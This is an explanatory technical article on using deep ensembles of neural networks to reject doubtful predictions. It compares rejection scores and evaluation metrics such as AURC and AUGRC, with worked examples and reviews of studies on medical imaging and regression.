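# Deep ensembles for selective prediction and error detection

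## Rejecting doubtful predictions, and what a deep ensemble is

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model answer some inputs and reject the rest. For instance, a classifier that reads medical scans can label the scans on which its confidence is high and leave the others to a radiologist. The answers it gives contain fewer mistakes, but the rejected cases require extra work. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks of the same design, trained separately on the same task, whose predicted probabilities are averaged. Averaging usually makes the predictions more accurate. It also yields a confidence score, so the system can withhold answers that score below a threshold. This works to the extent that wrong answers receive lower scores than right ones.

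The practice of rejecting doubtful predictions is much older than deep networks. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces it to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, which dealt with problems whose underlying probabilities are fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option, and used "risk-coverage trade-off" to describe how a classifier can gain accuracy by answering fewer inputs.

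### A predictor, a score and a threshold

A selective classifier combines a classifier $m$, a confidence score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$ (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). For an input $x$, it outputs the prediction $m(x)$ if $g(x) \geq \tau$ and otherwise rejects the input. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.

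The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a classification network, the softmax, usually produces one positive number per class, and the numbers sum to one. The largest is the single-model confidence. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) pointed out that rejection only needs a score that ranks inputs coherently, so this confidence can be useful even though some researchers object to treating softmax outputs as probabilities. For example, a network that reports about 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time is badly calibrated, meaning its confidence does not match its accuracy, but it can still rank its answers perfectly by scoring every correct answer above every wrong one.

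Practitioners normally choose the threshold using labelled data held out from training. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote a search procedure that takes a target error rate and returns a threshold that meets it with a stated probability. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.54% of the validation images correctly. For a target error rate of 1%, the threshold gave 78.6% coverage and 0.92% selective risk on new images.

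Each threshold gives a pair of values, coverage and selective risk, and these pairs trace the risk-coverage curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) includes this curve for a network on CIFAR-100, a harder image collection with a hundred classes. The network was wrong on about 29% of the images when it answered all of them, and on about 6% when it answered only the half it was most confident about. If the confidence score had ranked every error below every correct answer, the risk would have stayed at zero up to a coverage of 71%.

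### Eight predictions in order

The curve can be illustrated with eight predictions, sorted by score with the most confident first, of which the fifth and eighth are wrong. Accuracy over all eight is 75%. As the threshold falls, the system answers one input, then two, and so on until it answers all eight. The table gives the selective risk at each step for this order and for two other orders of the same six right and two wrong answers.

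| Inputs answered | Coverage | Errors in places 5 and 8 | Errors in places 2 and 8 | Errors in places 7 and 8 (perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 75% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Average (AURC) | | 0.095 | 0.230 | 0.049 |

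Swapping the second and fifth items turns the first order into the second. The predictions and the 75% accuracy stay the same, but a user who wants answers on half the inputs now gets one wrong answer in four instead of none.

The average of each column is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced both AURC and excess AURC (E-AURC), which is the AURC minus that of a perfect order at the same accuracy. For the first order the E-AURC is 0.095 − 0.049 = 0.046, and after the swap it is 0.181. A score that ranks at random has an expected AURC equal to the plain error rate, here 0.25, so after the swap the score is little better than chance. If several predictions share one score, their order is arbitrary, so *ShiftGuard* (2026), a recent evaluation of rejection scores for image classifiers, averages over random orders within the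 tied group.

Another common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example contains 6 × 2 = 12 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in ten of them under the first order, an AUROC of 0.83, and in seven under the swapped order, an AUROC of 0.58. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

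AUROC counts every misplaced pair equally, whereas AURC punishes confident errors much more heavily. *UtilityBench* (2026) contains a formula that makes the weights explicit. With $n$ predictions, an error in place $j$ adds

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

to the AURC. For eight predictions, an error in first place adds 0.340 and an error in last place 0.016, a ratio of nearly 22 to one. The weights depend on rank only. Two systems with errors in the same places have the same AURC even if one makes trivial mistakes and the other makes expensive ones.

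### Fewer errors, or a better order

A method can lower selective risk by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions. AURC combines the two effects, so a model can have a better AURC and still be unable to reach the accuracy a user needs. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe two hypothetical models that predict stock movements. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor who acts only on B's confident predictions never loses, while no confidence threshold removes A's 5% risk. Yet A has the better (lower) AURC, at 0.05 compared with about 0.23 for B. Galil and colleagues found a similar case among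 real classifiers for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half.

AUROC has the opposite weakness. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared a network that was right on 95.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images with a hypothetical second model. The second model has the same predictions and confidence scores, except that it is also wrong on the 300 correct answers in which the original had least confidence. It is no better at any threshold and worse at many. Yet its AUROC rises from 93.71 to 98.08, because the extra errors have low confidence scores and are therefore easy to detect. Its AURC correctly worsens, from 0.438 to 0.605 on the paper's scale. The conflict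 disappears when two models have equal accuracy, since Ding and colleagues proved that one model's ROC curve then dominates the other's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does.

This matters a great deal for ensembles, because averaging several networks changes some of the predictions as well as the scores. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, say that error-detection AUROCs cannot be compared directly between models, because each model makes different mistakes and so has a different detection problem.

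E-AURC was meant to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy, but it only partly does. A confidence score that ranks predictions at random has an E-AURC of about 0.049 when the classifier's error rate is 5% and about 0.216 when it is 25%, although the score is equally useless in both cases. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore proposes dividing E-AURC by its value for a random score, so that a perfect ranking always gets 0 and a random one gets 1.

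Traub and colleagues wanted to keep both ingredients and combine them more sensibly. They divide the number of wrong accepted answers by the number of all inputs, including the rejected ones, and call the result generalized risk. It is the chance that an incoming case ends in an undetected error. The area under its curve is the AUGRC, and for ordinary right-or-wrong scoring it depends on accuracy and AUROC alone:

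$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

The first term is the penalty for misplaced pairs, and the second is what remains when the ranking is perfect. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always improves the result, which is not true of AURC. In the eight-item example, the formula gives 0.063 before the swap and 0.109 after it, so it penalizes one confident error less than AURC does.

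The choice between AURC and AUGRC affects published rankings. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking scored better on AURC, largely because its competitor made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AUGRC has since come into use, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports it alongside AURC and AUROC. But most of the literature on ensembles predates AUGRC, so much of the evidence is reported as AURC or AUROC and has to be read together with accuracy.

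In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study the gap between a real classifier's curve and the perfect one. The total area of this gap is the E-AURC. They bound the gap by a sum of terms for label ambiguity, limits of the model, ranking errors, the finite size of the test set, and flaws of optimization or changes in the data. Changing the score cannot remove the label ambiguity. Rescaling the scores to match true frequencies also does little if it leaves their order unchanged. Galil and colleagues, however, measured clear AUROC gains from temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder inputs, so the two findings are compatible in principle, though they differ on the size of the benefit. Rabanser and Papernot see more promise in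 methods that change the ranking itself, including those that combine several models.

### The recipe

The theory of rejection already used several predictors at once. El-Yaniv and Wiener considered problems with noise-free labels in which one rule from a known, finite set is exactly right. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits all the training examples and answers only where these rules agree unanimously. The true rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong, and no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can have higher coverage. But nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a training set, and in 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv thought that even training enough of them for an ensemble would take a great deal of computation.

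Ensembles of neural networks had by then existed for decades as a way to improve accuracy. Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, tuned networks by cross-validation, that is, by testing them on data held out from training, and showed that an ensemble of similar networks could reduce the error that remained. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, whose work later papers usually date to 2017, asked whether the same device could also tell a user when to distrust a prediction. Their recipe for classification is short:

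1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss.
2. Give each of the $M$ networks its own random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train every network on the full training set, shuffled at random.
4. Keep the training runs separate, so that they can proceed in parallel.
5. For a new input, average the probabilities that the networks assign to each class.

A proper scoring rule is a measure of forecasts that gives its best expected value to the true probabilities, so a forecaster cannot gain by exaggerating. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is one. The squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, known as the Brier score, is another. Most existing classifiers therefore meet the first condition already, which is a large part of the method's appeal. In symbols, the last step is

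$$\bar p(y) = \frac{p_1(y)+p_2(y)+\dots+p_M(y)}{M}$$

where $p_m(y)$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $y$ for that input. The class with the largest average becomes the ensemble's answer, and the size of that average is the averaged confidence.

The third step differs from bagging, an older method often used to build decision-tree ensembles. Bagging trains each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling provided enough variety.

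They also offered an optional extra, adversarial training. For each training example it computes the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase the loss, moves every input value by 1% of its range in that direction, and trains on the altered copy as well. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this helped at every ensemble size. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as members were added. Current users tend to leave it out. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026)

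 is a case in point. That paper, on telling genuine astronomical detections from artefacts, uses one architecture, different random weights, the same dataset and averaged probabilities, with no adversarial examples in its description of the ensemble.

Part of an ensemble's benefit is higher accuracy. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. These error rates are at full coverage, before any predictions are rejected. An ensemble with fewer errors would have a lower AURC even if it ranked its predictions no better than a single network does.

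### The first test with a threshold

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also ran an early test of rejection. They trained networks on the MNIST digits and tested them on a mix of MNIST test images and NotMNIST images, which show letters in the same format. The networks could only answer with digits, so every answer to a letter was wrong. For each confidence threshold between 0 and 1, the researchers discarded the predictions below it and plotted the accuracy of the rest. They compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times while randomly switching off some of its units and averages the results. The ensembles were much more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout, which had low accuracy even at high thresholds because it labelled some letters as digits with great confidence.

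The result helped to establish the method, but it is weak evidence about error detection. Ashukha and colleagues object that such curves depend on the actual confidence values. At a threshold of 0.9, two methods may answer very different numbers of inputs, and the more cautious one can look better because it answers fewer. They recommend rejecting the same number of inputs for each method, as a risk-coverage curve does. The mixture of images is also a problem, because many of the errors were letters, which no network in the test could have classified correctly. A score could therefore do well by recognizing unfamiliar images, even if it was bad at finding the digits that the network had misread.

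## Turning the members' outputs into a rejection score

An ensemble of five networks produces five sets of class probabilities for each input, which must be reduced to one number before a rejection threshold can be applied. Averaging the members' confidence is one way to do this, but it hides disagreement. Five networks that all give a class a probability of 0.60 can have the same average as five that strongly disagree. Other scores measure the disagreement itself. In several direct tests, these rank errors less well than scores that also include the uncertainty common to all members, even though disagreement between separately trained networks seems like a sign that a prediction is unsafe.

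### Six scores for classification

For a given input, let $p_m(y)$ be member $m$'s probability for class $y$, $\bar p(y)$ the average over the $M$ members, $\hat y$ the ensemble's answer, and $\hat y_m$ the class that member $m$ would have chosen alone. Several of the scores use entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

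| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Averaged confidence | $\max_y \bar p(y)$ |
| Entropy of the average | $H(\bar p)$ |
| Mean member entropy | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$ |
| Mutual information | $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$ |
| Variance of member probabilities | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y \left(p_m(y)-\bar p(y)\right)^2$ |
| Share of dissenting votes | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathbb{1}[\hat y_m \neq \hat y]$ |

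A system rejects inputs whose averaged confidence is low. The other five scores measure uncertainty, so there it rejects the high values.

Averaged confidence and the entropy of the average depend only on the averaged prediction. Mean member entropy measures the uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, regardless of whether they predict the same class. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the mean member entropy. It is zero when all members give identical probabilities, however uncertain those probabilities are. It also equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between each member's prediction and the averaged one.

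Researchers commonly interpret the subtraction as separating two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and would remain after any amount of training, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Mean member entropy is used to estimate the first and mutual information to estimate the second. A scan too blurred to read should therefore make every member's prediction uncertain, while a rare condition should lead the members to conflicting predictions.

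The variance of member probabilities also equals the spread of the average prediction minus the members' mean spread, if spread is measured by $1-\sum_y p(y)^2$ instead of entropy. The share of dissenting votes is a much coarser score. With five members it can take at most six values, and it is zero whenever the vote is unanimous, so most inputs tie at zero when the ensemble is accurate.

### Three inputs and four members

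A task with two classes and four members shows how the scores can conflict. The members' probabilities for the first class are:

- Input A: 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60
- Input B: 0.99, 0.99, 0.41, 0.01
- Input C: 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55

The ensemble picks the first class every time. If its averaged probabilities are right, its chance of error is one minus the averaged confidence.

| | Input A | Input B | Input C |
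|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Predicted chance of error | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.688 |
| Mean member entropy (nats) | 0.673 | 0.211 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.462 | 0 |
| Variance of member probabilities | 0 | 0.344 | 0 |
| Share of dissenting votes | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Averaged confidence and the entropy of the average rank A and B equally and put C first for rejection. Mutual information puts B first and gives A and C the same score, so a system that uses it would answer C before B, although C has the higher predicted error. Variance and votes give the same order as mutual information. Mean member entropy errs in the opposite direction and ranks B as safer than A, because three of B's four members are very confident.

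The conflict can be much sharper. Suppose three members output 0.99 on a fourth input and one outputs 0.63. The averaged confidence is 0.90, so the predicted error is only 0.10, but the mutual information is 0.118 nats. A system that rejects on mutual information would therefore discard this answer before A or C, which are little better than chance.

### Matching the score to the loss

All of this assumes that the ensemble's probabilities are accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives a general argument for when a rejection score is the right one and shows exactly where this assumption is used.

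The argument has two steps. First, suppose a user knew the true expected loss of every answer, which for right-or-wrong scoring is the probability that the answer is wrong. The expected AURC is a weighted sum of these losses, using the weights $\alpha_j$ given earlier, which shrink from the first place in the ranking to the last. The sum is smallest when the smallest losses receive the largest weights, so the user minimizes it by accepting answers in order of increasing expected loss.

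The true losses are unknown, so the second step replaces them with an estimate. It treats each member as an equally plausible description of the truth. If member $m$ had the correct probabilities, the ensemble's answer $\hat y$ would be wrong with probability $1-p_m(\hat y)$. Averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(1-p_m(\hat y)\right) = 1-\bar p(\hat y) = 1-\max_y \bar p(y)$$

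which is one minus the averaged confidence. The same calculation for cross-entropy loss produces the entropy of the average, and for the Brier score it produces $1-\sum_y\bar p(y)^2$. Hofman and colleagues use the name total uncertainty for all three quantities. Their advice for selective prediction is to reject on total uncertainty, computed with the loss by which the user will judge the answers.

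Input B shows why a rejection score should use total uncertainty and not just one part of it. Under right-or-wrong scoring, B's total uncertainty is 40%. Someone who knew which member to believe would still be wrong 11% of the time on average, and the other 29 percentage points come from not knowing which member to believe. For input A, the first part is 40 points and the second is zero. The ensemble has to answer without knowing which member is right, so the 40% total is the relevant figure for both inputs.

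With two classes, all three versions of total uncertainty rank inputs in the same order, but with three or more they can differ. For example, the averaged prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a lower chance of error than (0.5, 0.5, 0), 0.40 against 0.50, so a system that uses averaged confidence would accept it first. A system that uses entropy would reject it first, because its remaining probability is spread over two classes, which gives it an entropy of 0.95 nats against 0.69. How the remaining probability is divided among the other classes matters under cross-entropy loss but doesn't affect whether the top answer is correct.

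Hofman and colleagues tested the advice with a random forest of 20 shallow decision trees on the forest-type dataset CoverType. Each of the three losses was lowest along the curve when they rejected with the matching score, most clearly for right-or-wrong scoring. Rejecting on the aleatoric or epistemic part alone did worse than rejecting on total uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the three versions of total uncertainty gave nearly the same curves because the two most likely classes held 98.9% of the probability on average. The choice between averaged confidence and entropy therefore matters little on such benchmarks, though this conclusion doesn't extend to the choice between total uncertainty and a measure of disagreement.

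Hofman and colleagues also call it somewhat questionable to judge mutual information by its performance in selective prediction, since it does not estimate the loss that selective prediction incurs. They found that it was the best of their epistemic scores at recognizing images from a dataset the model had not trained on. A score does well on that task by assigning high uncertainty to all unfamiliar images, including those the model classifies correctly.

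### When the average is itself wrong

The first step of the argument holds for any model, but the second assumes that the ensemble answers with its averaged prediction, that the user cares only about whether the answer is right, and that the averaged probabilities rank inputs by their true error rates.

The third assumption is the weakest. It doesn't require accurate probabilities, since a badly calibrated ensemble can still rank its answers well, but problems arise when inputs with the same averaged confidence have different true error rates. Suppose answers to inputs like B are wrong half the time, while answers to inputs like C are wrong 45% of the time, as predicted. Then C should come before B, and mutual information ranks them correctly while averaged confidence does not.

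Disagreement can therefore add information to averaged confidence if, among inputs with equal averaged confidence, the ensemble makes more errors on those with more disagreement. Whether it does depends on how the networks actually fail, which can't be calculated from the members' outputs alone. Disagreement also can't catch every error. If all the members give 0.99 to the same wrong class, averaged confidence is high, mutual information is zero, and a selective predictor using any of the six scores accepts the mistake.

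### The score depends on which model answers

The assumption that the ensemble answers with its average also matters in practice. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, considered three ways to answer: with one fixed network, with the average, or with a member picked at random for each input. They start from the cross-entropy between the answering model's prediction $p$ and the true distribution $q$,

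$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

and fill in the unknown $q$ in one of three ways: with a single reference network, with the average, or with each member in turn, averaging the results. Three ways to answer and three stand-ins for the truth give nine measures of total uncertainty. The entropy of the average is the case in which the average fills both roles.

They compared the measures using ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, averaged over the four datasets and five runs. The curve shows accuracy on accepted inputs as coverage runs from 50% to 100%, so a larger area is better.

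| Rejection score | Average of ten answers | One network answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.02 | 79.67 |
| The single network's own entropy | 89.20 | 87.50 |
| Mean member entropy | 90.11 | 87.95 |
| Mutual information | 90.07 | 88.12 |
| Entropy of the average | 90.23 | 88.12 |
| Cross-entropy of the single network with each member | 89.46 | 88.24 |
| Cross-entropy of the average with each member | 90.30 | 88.22 |

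The best score in each column takes the answering model as its first argument, which is the finding that Schweighofer and colleagues stress. But a mismatch does much more harm when the average answers. Using the single network's cross-entropy in place of the average's then worsens the result by 0.84 points, compared with 0.02 for the corresponding mistake when the single network answers.

All the answers in the right-hand column come from one network, so the choice of score cannot change how many are wrong. Replacing the network's own entropy with its cross-entropy against the ten members still raises the result from 87.50 to 88.24. The ensemble therefore improves the result only by ranking the same answers better, a finding that matters for the use of ensembles generally.

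In the left-hand column, mutual information alone does slightly worse than the entropy of the average, by 0.16 points. The winning score is the entropy of the average plus a form of disagreement, the mean divergence of the average from each member. In the example with four members it is 0.67 for input A, 0.69 for C and 1.80 for B, so it puts B last, as mutual information does, but keeps A ahead of C. It beats plain entropy by 0.07 points, with a spread of about 0.05 between runs, so disagreement may help a little when added to the entropy of the average. Both differences are small next to the gain of about seven points that any of these scores brings over the baseline. The comparison leaves out averaged confidence, which is not an information-theoretic measure.

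### A direct test on thyroid scans

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) compare averaged confidence with two measures of disagreement. Their ensemble of five networks classifies nodules as benign or malignant. They trained and tested it on 5,000 ultrasound images, of which 3,574 showed malignant nodules. They did this in five rounds, each holding back a different 1,000 images for testing. Before averaging, they used a separate set of 200 images to rescale each network's outputs so that its probabilities better matched observed frequencies.

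The three scores rank the same predictions, so accuracy is identical and any difference in AURC comes from the order alone.

| Rejection score | Mean AURC | Mean AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged confidence | 0.0310 | 0.0230 |
| Variance of member probabilities | 0.0362 | 0.0262 |
| Mutual information | 0.0450 | 0.0304 |

The order was the same in all five rounds. At the ensemble's mean accuracy of 88.8%, the AUGRC formula given earlier implies AUROCs of roughly 0.83, 0.80 and 0.76. Sadib and colleagues chose mutual information as their main score in advance because their hypothesis was about disagreement, but they report that both alternatives ranked errors better.

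The result fits the worked example. With two classes, mutual information is low both when every network gives probabilities near 0.5 and when every network confidently predicts the same class, and the networks in this study rarely disagreed. The cut-off that accepted 80% of the images was between 0.007 and 0.011 nats, compared with 0.46 for input B. All five members started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made their predictions more alike. Rescaling does not explain mutual information's poor result, because its AURC was similar without rescaling (0.0438).

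Sadib and colleagues also ranked the single networks' predictions by their own confidence and found an average AURC of 0.0324. The ensemble improved on that by 0.0014 with averaged confidence but did considerably worse than a single network with mutual information. Switching between the two ensemble scores made about ten times as much difference as going from one network to five. Anyone who tested the ensemble only with mutual information would have concluded that ensembles harm error detection on these images.

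The gap narrows when the score is part of a larger procedure. Sadib and colleagues simulated a triage rule that first sends an image to a radiologist if the score is too uncertain. For the remaining images, the rule recommends a needle biopsy if the averaged probability of cancer is high, recommends none if it is low, and sends those in between to the radiologist. This last step also rejects by averaged confidence, so it catches many ambiguous images that mutual information lets through. The rule sent the radiologist 31.1% of images with mutual information, 30.0% with variance and 32.3% with averaged confidence. It advised no biopsy for 0.39%, 0.22% and 0.14% of malignant nodules respectively, or about 14, 8 and 5 of 3,574. Averaged confidence made the fewest of these mistakes, which are the most serious kind, but the confidence intervals overlap and there are too few cases to be sure it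 is better.

### Scores for regression

In regression the target is a number, and the ensemble needs an error estimate in place of a class probability. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each network output a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and treated the ensemble as an equal mixture of the corresponding normal distributions. The combined mean and variance are

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

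The first term of the variance is the average noise that the members predict, and the second is their disagreement. The argument for using averaged confidence in classification also supports using $\sigma_*^2$ as the rejection score for regression, because $\sigma_*^2$ is the expected squared error of answering $\mu_*$ if each member is an equally plausible description of the truth.

Suppose four members all predict 10 for one input, each with a variance of 9. For a second input they predict 8, 9, 11 and 12, each with a variance of 1. Adding the average member variance to the variance of the predictions gives 9 + 0 = 9 for the first input and 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 for the second, so the second answer is safer. If inputs were ranked by disagreement alone, the first would score zero and be accepted first.

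Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, tested disagreement on 20 regression tasks, 18 with tabular data and two with images. Their networks output a lower and an upper bound, meant to contain the target 95% of the time, and a point estimate between the two. For an ensemble of five such networks, they compared two disagreement scores, the variance of the members' point estimates and the spread of their bounds, with the width of the ensemble's combined interval. The width is closer to a measure of total uncertainty, because it is the average width of the members' intervals plus a margin that grows with their disagreement.

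They report the results as selection efficiency. Ranking by interval width has an efficiency of 0, ranking by the actual errors has an efficiency of 1, and a negative value means that the score does worse than width. The table shows medians over the 18 tabular datasets for two losses, the root mean squared error of the point estimates and the interval score. The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the target.

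| Rejection score | Efficiency on point error | Efficiency on interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of members' point estimates | −0.34 | −0.62 |
| Spread of members' bounds | −0.37 | −0.55 |
| Learned gate (a different, single model) | 0.65 | 0.87 |

On point error, each disagreement score did worse than width on 18 of the 20 datasets. On the interval score, the two did worse on 13 and 14, respectively, of the 19 datasets where the comparison was possible. There were exceptions, such as a set of New York taxi records on which both disagreement scores were clearly better than width on both losses.

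Rubi and Katz explain that comparing disagreement with interval width as predictors of point error somewhat favors width. The point estimate always lies inside the interval, so whenever the interval contains the target, the error cannot exceed the width. The study also does not test $\sigma_*^2$ itself, since the networks output bounds instead of variances. Rubi and Katz report that disagreement did worst relative to width on tasks where the amount of noise varies most between inputs, as one would expect of a score that ignores noise. But they measure this variation by the correlation between interval width and error, so the result partly restates that width works well on those tasks.

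Width also has a weakness, which shows why the score should match the loss. In the single models that Rubi and Katz trained, width had an AUROC of 0.72 for finding point estimates with large errors but only 0.38 for finding intervals that missed the target, which is worse than chance because wide intervals miss less often. The ensemble's disagreement had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.59 for finding misses, so it carries information about them that width lacks, but not enough to make it the better score overall.

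The learned gate in the table is a small output layer on the same network as the predictor, trained with it to accept inputs on which the loss is low. A gate trained on the interval loss detected missed intervals with an AUROC of 0.79. Each prediction requires only one network instead of five, although Rubi and Katz train a separate model for each acceptance rate. The gate has access to the network's internal features, which none of the ensemble scores use. Part of its advantage comes from joint training, since the error on accepted inputs rose by a median of 5.6% when Rubi and Katz trained a gate afterwards on a frozen network.

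### Learning the score from past errors

If averaged confidence and disagreement each contain information the other lacks, a system could learn to combine them using inputs held out from training, whose labels reveal the ensemble's errors. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes this for medical images. It trains a small network to predict from two numbers per image whether the ensemble's answer is wrong, and uses the estimated probability of error as the rejection score. The user then sets targets for accuracy and for the share of images rejected, and a search picks the threshold that best balances them.

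Nguyen Hong and colleagues tested DEGRE on twelve public datasets of CT, MRI and X-ray images. They report an AURC on average 68.2% lower than that of the standard ensemble, which ranks predictions by averaged confidence after temperature scaling. The table shows the six datasets for which they give full results, using ensembles of five members. It also includes isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from confidence to accuracy.

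| Dataset | Averaged confidence | Isotonic regression | DEGRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT hemorrhage | 0.0334 | 0.0329 | 0.0089 |
| Intracranial hemorrhage | 0.0221 | 0.0221 | 0.0043 |
| SARS-CoV-2 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0020 |
| COVID-QU-Ex | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 |
| Brain tumor | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Brain cancer | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

The reductions are very large on the first three datasets. On the other three, the standard ensemble already has an AURC below 0.001, so even a high percentage reduction is a tiny change in risk.

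Neither of DEGRE's two inputs measures how far the members differ, although Nguyen Hong and colleagues credit the gains to learning from both confidence and disagreement. In the paper's formulas, the first input is averaged confidence. The second, which the paper labels "ensemble disagreement" and describes in the abstract as variance, is the entropy of the averaged prediction. This entropy is the same for any two sets of members with the same average, whether or not the members agree. DEGRE would therefore have to give inputs A and B from the worked example exactly the same score.

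In a task with two classes the second input is entirely redundant. If the averaged confidence is $c$, the entropy is

$$-c\log c-(1-c)\log(1-c)$$

which falls steadily as $c$ rises from 0.5 to 1. The small network then receives the same information twice, and its output is a function of averaged confidence alone. If that function assigns less risk to higher confidence throughout, the order of the predictions does not change and neither does the AURC. The results for isotonic regression illustrate the point, since it also relearns the link between confidence and accuracy without reversing any order, and it barely moves the AURC on the first three datasets. With three or more classes the entropy does add something, namely how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, but that is still a property of the average.

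The gains on two-class tasks, which normally include deciding whether a head scan shows a hemorrhage, must therefore have another source. The small network may have found a range of confidence in which more confident answers were wrong more often, and reversed the order there. That would be a real improvement if the same pattern held for new patients. Alternatively, DEGRE may have used a different average, since its formula allows unequal weights for the members. Both its answers and its confidences could then differ from those of the standard ensemble. Nguyen Hong and colleagues tested a variant that reweights the members for each image and then applies an ordinary threshold. On COVID-QU-Ex with three members, its AURC was 0.0025, compared with 0.0028 for the standard ensemble and 0.0018 for DEGRE, but this experiment does not show what weights DEGRE used.

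Chance is a third possible explanation for DEGRE's gain on the head CT data. Every rejection rate reported for that dataset is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 images. One method rejected nothing and had an accuracy of 90%, which would mean three errors. With 30 images, moving one error from 13th to 27th place in the ranking lowers the AURC by 0.025, about as much as DEGRE's entire gain of 0.0245.

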